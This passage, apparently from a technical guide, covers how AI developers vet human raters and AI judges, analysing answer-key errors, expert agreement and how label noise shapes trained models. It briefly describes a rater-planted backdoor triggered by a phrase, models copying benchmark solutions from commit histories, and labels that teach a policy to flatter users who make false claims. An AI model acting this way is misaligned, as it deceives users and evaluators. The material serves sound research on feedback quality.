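The developer can retrain a rater who misunderstood and test them on new questions. When a rater fails, the developer should also re-collect a sample of the labels that rater has produced since last passing, because the problem may have started well before the failed test. An AI judge usually needs a revised prompt instead, and the developer should retest it on new questions, because a prompt written to fix particular errors will do well on the questions that revealed them.

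If raters take a short test every week, many good ones will eventually fail by chance. When passing requires at least 8 correct answers out of 10, a rater who is right 90% of the time has a 7% chance of failing each test and a 52% chance of failing at least once in ten weeks. Pooling the results over several weeks avoids this and gives a more precise estimate of accuracy, but takes longer to reveal a sudden decline.

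An overall score can also hide systematic error. Suppose an AI judge answers 50 questions, and the better response is the longer one in half of them. The judge gets all 25 of those right but only 15 of the other 25. It scores 80% overall, the same as a judge that makes 10 random errors, but training on its labels would teach a model to write longer answers. The developer should include enough questions in which a superficial feature such as length favors the wrong response, and score them separately.

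### Recognisable and easy questions

Once raters recognise the test questions, the score measures only how carefully they work when they know someone is checking. Raters on the same platform can also tell each other which questions are tests. If the system records how long each label takes, the developer can look for raters who spend much longer on test questions than on similar ordinary ones.

An AI judge may have seen public questions and their answers during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this problem in a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some reference solutions or task descriptions, sometimes word for word. Those models were solving tasks, not judging responses, but a judge could recall answers in the same way, so newly written,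 unpublished questions are safer.

Questions with certain answers also tend to be easier than the real work. Even OpenAI's researchers agreed much less often on hard summary comparisons than on easy ones, so a test built only from clear cases would overstate almost any rater's reliability. Planting errors that are harder to spot helps bring the test closer to the difficulty of the real work. For contested comparisons of style or tone, there may be no equally hard question with a known answer. A high score on the test is then evidence of attention more than of good judgement.

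### When the answer key is wrong

A wrong answer key penalises correct answers, and this can happen even after careful checking. Three software engineers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified before publication. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole set.

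In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones. One task asked for a fix to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one case, the original code change fixed three problems, but the task described only one.

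OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

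Some of these faults were instead tests too weak to catch incomplete solutions. The best model on SWE-bench Pro had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Even if it solved every sound task, it also passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests may explain some of those passes, and leaked answers may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

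A much smaller error rate in the key would be enough to spoil a rater test. If 10% of the labels in a two-option test are wrong, and the rater's errors are unrelated to the key's, a rater with 90% true accuracy will match the key on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the questions. The 33-question rule would then reject 38% of these good raters instead of 4%. If the key's errors are systematic, the test favours the wrong people, because raters who share the key writer's bias score higher than accurate ones. A second person should answer every question without seeing the key, and the developer should keep checking questions that otherwise reliable raters miss.

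### A simulator as the answer key

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *AlignDiff*, trained simulated robots to adjust how they moved, for example by going faster or holding the torso higher. For each attribute, 100 crowd workers watched pairs of three-second videos and chose which robot showed more of it, or marked the two as equal. Each worker labelled different videos, so the researchers could not measure agreement between workers from the original labels. For a two-legged robot called Walker, they instead compared the labels with the true speed and torso height recorded by the physics engine.

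The workers matched the simulator on 85.55% of labels for speed and 84.25% for torso height. Without the "equal" answers, they matched on 96.96% and 98.16%. If no "equal" answer counted as a match, these figures imply that the workers chose "equal" on about 12% of speed labels and 14% of height labels, and picked the wrong robot on only about 3% and 2%. Most mismatches therefore came from workers who could not see a difference that the simulator could measure. A developer who allows ties has to decide how to score them before setting a pass mark.

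Dong and colleagues also trained robots on labels that were correct by construction because a script computed them from the simulator. When people sorted videos of the trained robots by the intended strength of an attribute, they were right 73.9% of the time for robots trained on the scripted labels and 85.0% for those trained on the crowd's labels. The crowd labels' advantage came from two of the three robots, and an automatic measure slightly favored the scripted labels. In this one experiment, the source with the higher known-answer score produced behavior that was harder for people to read.

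The simulator had no value for one attribute, how human the movement looked. Three workers later labelled the same 100 pairs, and all three agreed on 72% of them for this attribute, compared with 84% for speed.

### Preference pairs without a correct answer

Many preference pairs have this problem too. If 60% of careful people prefer response A, a rater who picks B hasn't made a mistake. *How Humans Help LLMs* raises this as the first of two objections to the usual ways of monitoring raters. The second is that the trained model's performance is a poor measure of any one rater's effort, because it is known late and reflects data from many raters, often mixed with AI-generated data.

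The paper models a rater who considers each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin. If careful raters choose A with probability p and an expert chooses it with probability q, the rater matches the expert with probability

1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

On pairs where p and q are both 0.9, a fully careful rater matches the expert 82% of the time, and a rater who guesses at random does so 50% of the time. If p and q are both 0.6, the careful rater matches the expert only 52% of the time. Telling the two raters apart takes fewer than 20 pairs of the first kind and more than 5,000 of the second, if we accept a 5% risk of one type of error and a 10% risk of the other.

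Real datasets mix questions that divide opinion to different degrees. The researchers estimated how evenly opinion splits in four datasets, using trained preference models where no direct figures existed. In three of them, even an ideal expert check would need between 100 and 500 labels per rater to reach reasonable error rates. They note that a company that could pay experts for that much checking could hire them to label the data instead. The fourth dataset, Skywork, had clearer preferences and needed far fewer labels.

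Their alternative is the repeat test. If δ is the probability that a careful rater is unsure enough to guess the second time, the two labels match with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

At δ = 0.05, a fully careful rater is consistent on 97.5% of repeated pairs and a rater who chooses at random is consistent on 50%, regardless of how divided the public is. This advantage depends on careless raters choosing at random. A rater who always picks the longer response, without reading either, will be perfectly consistent.

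The researchers then consider how a company should pay raters whose effort it can't observe. A binary contract adds a fixed bonus to the base pay if the rater passes a threshold, while a linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. Both fall short of an ideal contract based on perfect knowledge of quality, because most people dislike uncertain pay and the company has to compensate them for it. The researchers prove that with n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the binary contract and 1/n under the linear one, and that no other contract can improve on the 1/n rate. Going from 100 to 400 checks would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its earlier size under the binary contract and to 25% under the linear one.

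More informative checks also reduce the shortfall, so the researchers favour repeats over expert review when preferences are divided. They support the contract results with proofs and numerical calculations, not a trial on paid raters. Paying for consistency would also reward a rater who always picks the longer response, so a company using such a contract would still need some known-answer questions in which the longer response is clearly worse.

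## Comparing a source with a panel of experts

For some of the hardest work, such as judging a treatment plan or a legal argument, the developer has no answer key. The developer can instead ask a panel of specialists to label a sample of the items, then count how often the source agrees with them. The result depends on who sits on the panel, and even a perfect source will disagree with the specialists when they make mistakes.

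### Setting up the panel

An expert here is someone who judges the task better than the people or models already doing it. Developers should test for expertise, because people's own claims to it can be unreliable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowd workers and 80.8% for local students with a background in English. The researchers suspect that the recruitment platform never made clear that "expertise" meant linguistics. A few questions with known answers would have distinguished these groups better than the label "expert" did.

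Experts also need clear instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle images, paid specialists $250 an hour. Its team ran several pilot rounds and rewrote the instructions before the main labelling, which raised the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness from 61% to 75%. The pilot items should stay out of the final comparison.

Three experts per item is a sensible minimum. With only one, the developer can't tell the source's errors from the expert's quirks, and if two experts disagree, there is no majority.

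Like other raters, the experts should first label alone, without seeing the source's answers. Discussing their differences afterwards catches mistakes and exposes vague instructions, but it also lets a confident member sway the rest. The developer should therefore keep the labels from before the discussion. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), three trained experts settled their labels by discussion and majority vote, while five crowd workers' labels were settled by majority vote alone. Any difference between the two sets of labels could come from the discussion as well as the expertise.

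The developer can combine the experts' judgments by majority vote for choices and by median for scores, with an extra expert to settle ties. To measure a single expert's performance, the developer should compare that expert with a verdict that leaves out their own vote, because including it inflates the agreement. For example, if experts are each right on 90% of two-option items and err independently, an expert matches the majority of a three-person panel on 91% of items when they are on the panel, but on only 88% when they are not.

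*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found that its AI grader matched the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 judgements. When the researchers compared each physician with the other two, using a fourth to settle disagreements, the average match was 92.3%. The grader therefore agreed with a panel about as often as a physician did, at least on responses from the one model used for this check.

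### The limit set by expert disagreement

Suppose a source is right with probability s and an expert with probability e, and their errors are independent. On items with two options,

agreement = s × e + (1 − s) × (1 − e)

A source that is right 80% of the time and an expert who is right 90% of the time will agree on 0.72 + 0.02 = 74% of items. The table gives the agreement rates for other sources when every expert is right 90% of the time.

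| Source's true accuracy | Agreement with one expert | Agreement with the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 78% |
| 90% | 82% | 88% |
| 100% | 90% | 97% |

Two of these experts would agree with each other 82% of the time, so the developer should compare the source's 74% with 82%, not 100%. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study, the researchers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, so the raters' agreement of about 77% with the researchers is stronger than it looks. Anthropic's 2022 figure of 63% agreement between crowd workers and researchers is hard to interpret without knowing how often the researchers agreed with each other.

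Shared mistakes, by contrast, raise agreement. If the 80% source repeats every error the expert makes and adds an equal number of its own, the two agree on 90% of items, which is more than two independent experts would. If their errors never coincide, they agree on 70%. A source that agrees with experts more often than the experts agree with each other may be more accurate than they are, or it may have learned their mistakes.

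Reading the disagreements helps tell these apart. For *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a senior physician reviewed 74 cases in which one human annotator had contradicted seven unanimous AI judges. The review identified six recurring features of the disputed answers, including medical terms that don't exist. Hiding who gave which verdict would make such a review fairer. The reviewer should also examine some items everyone agreed on, because shared mistakes don't appear as disagreements.

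The limit can also move as the responses change. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared how clinicians' scoring guides and AI-written ones ranked the same outputs. In the first four experiments, the median rank correlation was 0.47 to 0.57 between clinicians and 0.34 to 0.44 between clinicians and AI. In the last three, it was 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians and 0.42 to 0.46 between clinicians and AI. Part of this shift came from clinicians agreeing less with each other, possibly because the outputs had bunched near the top of the scale. A developer should repeat the comparison as the model being trained improves.

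### Comparisons at Baichuan and in medicine

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a check at the Chinese AI company Baichuan. Trained in-house annotators and raters hired from the general public each labelled 209 preference pairs as better, worse or the same. The two groups agreed on 70% and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5%. Excluding ties, they agreed on 77%.

The company then tested an AI judge, based mainly on GPT-4, on 85 pairs. The team chose these mostly from cases on which the two human groups had disagreed. The judge matched the trained annotators on 64% of the pairs and the outside raters on 44%. Its higher agreement with the trained annotators is mildly encouraging. Yan and colleagues compare the 64% with the 70% to argue that AI labels are less consistent with experts than human labels are, but this selection of pairs means the comparison doesn't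 support their claim.

Even that reading is uncertain. Yan and colleagues also report that the trained annotators differed from both other groups in 9% of cases. If all three percentages describe the same 85 pairs, the two human groups must have agreed on at least 62% of them, which is hard to reconcile with a sample chosen for disagreement.

There are larger comparisons in medicine. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains health conversations and criteria for judging an AI model's responses. Its developers checked the model grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians who decided whether responses met the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between the grader and physicians and among physicians. The grader's macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, was 0.709. Physicians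 chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of the labels but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

The grader thus came close to the human level, but the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements from 186 physicians to find out why. Differences in strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so replacing a few unusual panel members would have changed little. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, whereas real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. A developer can supply missing context, but missing context and ambiguous phrasing together explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest was specific to the case. The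 median case had only two physicians, too few to separate stable differences of opinion from momentary errors.

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) compared three leading AI models with physicians on five grading tasks. The table shows the best-performing model on each task.

| Task | Best AI judge | Judge and physicians | Physicians with each other |
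|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer teaching cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 77% |
| Emergency department cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% |
| NEJM case conferences | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Grey Matters management cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 95% |

Picking the best judge after seeing the results makes AI judges as a group look more reliable than they are. On the landmark cases, the other two models matched physicians on only 28% to 30% of responses. Whether a judge scored above or below the physicians also changed with the task. Claude's average score was 17 points below the physicians' on the case conferences and 4 points above it in the emergency cases. Success on one task is weak evidence of success on another, which is why *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends testing a judge separately on each criterion.

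Buckley and colleagues also trained a smaller open model on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose from 82% to 92% on the case conferences and from 46% to 61% on the landmark cases. A judge trained this way learns the panel's habits along with its knowledge. The researchers suspect that their model gave one generous grade because it had learned from a lenient physician. A developer who tunes a judge to one panel should test it against different experts.

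The choice of expert can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 17 items and too strict on 1 when compared with one clinician, but too lenient on 9 and too strict on 2 when compared with another. Adding AI judges did not remove the problem. Four AI judges unanimously called 31 responses appropriate, but the stricter clinician agreed with only 74% of those verdicts.

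### The Alternative Annotator Test

None of these percentages settles whether an AI judge is good enough to replace human annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule for that decision. It accepts a judge that represents the rest of a panel about as well as a member of the panel does. At least three people and the judge label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. The developer then takes these steps:

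1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, work out what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the absent annotator. For numerical scores, use the distance from the others' scores instead.
2. Calculate ρ_f, the proportion of items on which the judge did at least as well as the annotator, and ρ_h, the proportion on which the annotator did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
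3. Choose an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. If it is, the judge wins against that annotator.
5. Repeat for every annotator, and apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins.
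6. Accept the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose the judge does better than the first annotator on 20 of 100 items, worse on 15 and equally well on 65. Then ρ_f is 0.85 and ρ_h is 0.80. The item-by-item differences have a standard deviation of 0.59, so with ε = 0.1

t = (0.80 − 0.85 − 0.1) / (0.59 / √100) ≈ −2.5

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007. With a panel of three, the judge has to win at least twice. After the correction, that requires two p-values below about 0.018 or all three below about 0.027.

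Without the allowance (ε = 0), the same judge would have a p-value of about 0.2 and fail. If the counts were reversed, so that the judge did better on 15 items and worse on 20, t would again be −2.5 with the allowance of 0.2 for expert panels, and the judge would win against an annotator who did better than it did. Calderon and colleagues defend the larger allowance on the grounds that experts are expensive. That is reasonable for someone with a fixed research budget, but a wrong label does the same harm in training whatever it cost. A developer vetting a feedback source should therefore also report the result at ε = 0.

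Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompting. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compared conversations with different models. Of the ten tasks, this is the closest to preference labelling.

The test can also pass a poor judge when most of the labels are the same. Experts rating whether summaries were consistent with their sources gave the top score 89% of the time. A small Mistral model passed on this question because its scores were similarly skewed, although its ratings of the summaries overall correlated at only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

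The same people also have to label all the items, which rarely happens in crowd work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after replacing one of the three with the AI judge's label. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10% in at least about 95% of the resamples. For a panel with an alpha of 0.28, this means alpha can drop by about 0.07.

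In simulations with 200 items, the new test accepted 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the human annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On real data, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 95 if each judge could use its best prompting method. The second count is generous, since trying up to five methods gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. On one image dataset with independent correct labels, eight of the nine judge-and-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

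Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can start to pass when alpha falls below 0.1. They acknowledge that no test based on human labels can rule out a bias that the judge shares with the human labelers. Both tests measure how well a judge fits in with a panel, so a pass predicts a better-aligned policy only to the extent that the panel's verdicts describe what the policy should do.

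### When experts are the right standard

The case for experts is strongest on questions of fact. A physician may notice that a dose is dangerous, and if no untrained rater knows this, adding more of them to the vote won't help. But when a task needs only ordinary knowledge and care, a group can do better than a specialist. As calculated earlier, the majority of five independent raters who are each right 80% of the time is right on about 94% of items, compared with 90% for an expert who is right 90% of the time.

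Pooling crowd workers' labels had some success in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), where the workers labelled TikTok content for hate speech. An independent expert relabelled 120 items and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The result was less favourable in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), where crowd workers agreed with the study's human coders consistently less than language models did.

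It is less clear that experts should decide questions of taste. If the aim is a reply that users enjoy reading, their reactions are direct evidence, while an editor's preference for short sentences is just one more person's taste. The argument for experts is that they notice flaws, such as padding or false warmth, that readers miss at a glance but would care about on reflection.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that crowd workers' ratings of supportive messages agreed only weakly with experts' (the median weighted kappa was 0.33) and were higher on average for 18 of 21 qualities. The researchers conclude that people without training overrate empathy, but the people these messages are meant to comfort usually have no training either. The study used the experts' ratings as its standard, so it can't show whose ratings better predict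 whether someone feels supported.

Expertise covers only part of the judgement on questions of values. Suppose a user asks for help with a legal but risky fast. A physician can estimate the danger, but medical training doesn't settle how much risk an adult should be free to take. Supporters of expert panels can reply that someone has to decide, and that people who know the law and the likely consequences will apply a written policy more consistently than a crowd. But a small panel with similar backgrounds may agree because its members share the same values, and the developer may mistake their agreement for accuracy.

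Majority votes make this worse. Calderon and colleagues point out that only one annotator, often from an underrepresented group, may recognise a message as offensive. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that followed the larger of two groups often passed. They suggest running the test separately within each group, which costs much more because it requires at least three labels per item from every group.

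A cheaper option is to split the question between two groups. Specialists can judge what would probably happen if the user followed the advice, and a broader group can judge whether the model should give it. The developer then scores the source against each group on its question.

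## How labelling errors carry over into the trained model

These checks give a developer a source's agreement rate, known-answer score and rate of agreement with experts. All three are averages, so they don't show which labels are wrong. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the policy can learn that pattern, whereas scattered mistakes mostly make training less efficient.

### Random errors weaken a preference

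Suppose a share p of careful judges would prefer response A to response B, and accidents flip a share e of the labels. The recorded votes for A come from judges who prefer A and whose labels survived, and from judges who prefer B and whose labels flipped. Their share is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

If 80% of careful judges prefer A and accidental errors flip 20% of labels, A still wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 68% of the recorded comparisons. The table shows the result for this pair at other flip rates.

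| Labels flipped | Recorded preference for A | Gap between the fitted scores | Labels needed, relative to clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 9.2 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.24 | 38.5 |

The last column gives the number of labels a developer needs at each error rate to be equally sure that most judges prefer A. More data can compensate for random errors, but a 40% error rate requires almost 40 times as much.

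Smaller gaps between a reward model's scores don't affect best-of-N sampling as long as the order is right, because it simply picks the highest-scoring response. In reinforcement learning, smaller gaps give the reward less weight relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the policy changes less.

Labelling errors also shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. With 20% of labels flipped, a response that every careful judge rejects still wins 20% of its comparisons, so its score can be at most ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, below the other response's. That is less than twice the 0.75-point gap that the same error rate produces for a pair on which careful judges split 80 to 20. A reply with dangerous instructions can therefore score only moderately lower than a safe one.

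The formula assumes that accidental errors affect both labels equally, which may not be true of safety labels. Suppose raters miss 30% of harmful responses but wrongly flag only 5% of harmless ones. If 60% of careful judges would call a response harmful, the recorded share is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44%. The majority verdict changes from harmful to harmless, although only 20% of the labels are wrong. The less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave lower harm scores, so they may also have missed harm more often than they wrongly flagged it. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer could not have used those traits to screen these raters out in advance.

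### More raters or more pairs

If five independent raters who are each right 70% of the time label the same pair, their majority is right about 84% of the time, but those five labels could have covered five different pairs.

For close comparisons, the number of labels needed grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate, so 1,000 labels on separate pairs with a 30% error rate are worth about 160 correct ones. If the developer instead collects five votes on each of 200 pairs, the error rate falls to 16%, but the 200 verdicts are worth only about 90 correct labels. When errors are random and new pairs are cheap, labelling more pairs once each is better. Voting makes more sense when suitable prompts are scarce or the developer needs trustworthy labels for a test set.

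### Systematic errors teach a rule

Suppose two panels label the same 1,000 preference pairs. In 250 of these pairs, the user has made a false claim, and one response flatters the user by agreeing while the other, better response politely corrects the claim. Each panel gets 200 pairs wrong, and all the raters within a panel make the same mistakes. One panel, the scattered panel, makes mistakes that follow no pattern, and 50 of them fall among those 250 pairs. The other, the flattered panel, makes all 200 of its mistakes by choosing the agreeable response.

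| | Scattered panel | Flattered panel |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 100% | 100% |
| Score on known-answer questions drawn from all pairs | 80% | 80% |
| Score on known-answer questions without a false claim | 80% | 100% |
| Share of false-claim pairs in which the correction wins | 80% | 20% |
| Fitted score of the correction minus that of the flattering response | +1.4 | −1.4 |

Perfect agreement is unrealistic, but adding random errors at the same rate to both panels would lower their agreement equally. A panel of accurate experts would match both on 80% of pairs, but a policy trained on the scattered panel's labels would tend to correct mistaken users, while one trained on the flattered panel's labels would tend to agree with them. If none of the developer's test questions involved a mistaken user, the flattered panel would look like the better source.

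Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the effect of patterned errors in simulations where they knew the true preference. They flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, either at random or according to a feature unrelated to that preference, and fitted a model with the standard DPO loss. On average, the learned preference pointed about 22 degrees away from the true one after random flips and about 34 degrees away after feature-linked flips, compared with about 9 degrees in both sets of simulations when the labels were correct. Adjusting the loss for the overall flip rate brought the size of the learned preference closer to the truth but left the angles almost unchanged.

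A deliberate attack would be even harder to detect from an average. Casper and colleagues describe a malicious rater who prefers harmful responses only when a certain trigger phrase appears, which could plant a backdoor in the policy. Such a rater could score 100% on known-answer questions that never contain the phrase. The researchers say it is unclear how feasible this attack is against RLHF, although similar attacks on other kinds of fine-tuning have worked with very few examples.

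Comparisons can also mislead when raters overlook a benefit. In another of Casper and colleagues' examples, action A is always worth 1 to the rater. Action B is worth 10, but the rater recognises this in only 40% of cases and otherwise judges it worthless. The rater therefore prefers A in 60% of comparisons, and the reward model scores A higher, even though the rater's valuations of B average 4. A consistency test could miss this error, because the rater might make the same choices each time.

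### Experiments with flipped labels

The most direct way to study random error is to corrupt a known share of the labels and train on the result. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this for summaries and helpful dialogue in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct and used them to label pairs of responses from a 770-million-parameter language model, which they then trained with DPO. They used the same reward model to measure how often the trained policy beat the model it started from.

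When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but it did harm at 50%.

If raters' errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, raising agreement from 73% to 80% means cutting the share of wrong labels from about 16% to about 11%. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, that would probably have raised the win rate by less than 5 points. The same 5-point reduction in error would help a developer much more if their raters were close to guessing.

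Gao and colleagues compared three types of noise and found that they did similar harm at the same noise rate. The first flipped labels at random, the second made errors more likely on closely matched pairs, and the third added independent random errors to each response's score. None consistently favoured a feature such as length or flattery, so the result doesn't show that the type of error is unimportant in general.

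Removing uncertain pairs helped against two of these types, even when it discarded more than half of the data. It did not help when label flips were equally likely on every pair, because the filter removed correct and incorrect labels in the same proportion. The researchers measured uncertainty with the same reward model that defined which labels were correct. No developer has such a model, so a real filter would probably work less well.

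Later experiments used newer models and found the same accelerating loss. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons from the public dataset UltraFeedback after flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. They also tested methods that try to repair the damage. rDPO adjusts the training loss for an overall flip rate, which the researchers supplied. *PLC-DPO* (2026) and Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, use the policy's preferences during training to estimate which labels are wrong, and adjust those. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a separate reward model preferred each policy to one trained with DPO on the unflipped labels.

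| Method | 0% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO | not tested | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The last two rows are less reassuring than they look, partly because both methods beat DPO even without added flips. Some of their advantage therefore comes from something other than repairing those flips. The figures are also from after two passes over the data, and after one pass both methods were at about 39%. At most half of the labels that RW-DPO marked as suspect were ones the researchers had flipped.

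When each pair has only one label, there is a limit to how well any method can find the wrong ones. Luo and colleagues show that if two responses' true scores differ by one point and a label is as likely to be flipped as correct, even someone who knew those scores would misjudge whether a label was flipped at least 27% of the time. Systematic errors are even harder to find, because a model that has learned from wrong labels to prefer flattery will make predictions that match those labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes predicting flips from features of each pair, and tests this on flips generated from such features. Luo and colleagues point out that this approach is statistically reliable only if the assumed model of what causes the errors is correct.

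*CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and every training method it compared performed worse as the share of flipped labels rose. Ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to the flips. Methods that applied one correction to the whole dataset declined more slowly but still performed noticeably worse at the higher flip rates.

### Errors in an answer key used for training

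Developers often train models on maths and programming with verifiable rewards, where the model earns a reward if its response matches an answer key or passes a test, so the key or test is the feedback source. Some earlier studies concluded that this training works almost as well with wrong answer keys as with right ones.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked a set of maths answers that earlier researchers had treated as entirely wrong. At least 16% were correct, often because a problem had several valid answers or the checker didn't recognise an equivalent form. After they removed those answers, a model trained on the rest did 9% worse on the MATH-500 benchmark than one trained on correct answers. The wrong answers had come from the same base model, so training rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. Its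 average reward was 149% higher on the wrong answers, which a developer watching only the reward could have mistaken for success.

Smaller error rates did much less harm. With 10% of the answers wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a fairly similar result. In most of its seven combinations of model and subject, models trained with up to 30% of the answers wrong performed nearly as well as those trained on clean data. The studies differ less about moderate error than Zhu and Kang's title suggests, and Zhu and Kang disagree with earlier work mainly about very high error rates.

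Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of real human errors. They took 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset in which a model turns a question into a database query, and found errors in 372 of them, or 62%. They trained five models on the original tasks and on corrected versions. Accuracy was 5% to 12% lower after training on the originals. This is one of the clearer links between the measured accuracy of human-made labels and the accuracy of a model trained on them, but the standard for a correct database query is much more definite than the standard for most preference pairs.

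### Training on sources with measured agreement

Few studies of preference labels appear to measure a source's kappa or known-answer score, train a policy on its labels and then test that policy. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that flip labels artificially or compare a few sources. A developer therefore can't look up how much better a policy will be if its raters reach a kappa of 0.6 instead of 0.4.

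Lee, Phatale and colleagues came close to such a test in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They measured how often an AI judge, Google's PaLM 2 Large, agreed with existing human preference labels. They then trained one reward model on the judge's labels and another on the human labels, used each to train a policy, and had people evaluate the policies' outputs.

| Task | Judge's agreement with human labels | Policy trained on the judge's labels | Policy trained on human labels |
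|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | Preferred to the starting model 71% of the time | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | Preferred to the starting model 63% of the time | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 88% of responses harmless | 76% |

The judge disagreed with the human labels on 22% to 31% of the pairs, but the policy trained on the judge's labels and the one trained on human labels were about equally good on the first two tasks. On harmlessness, the policy trained on the judge's labels did better. If the human labels had been a perfect standard, training on them should have worked best, so some of the judge's disagreements may have corrected human errors. The harmlessness measure also doesn't count helpfulness, so a policy could have scored well by evading more questions.

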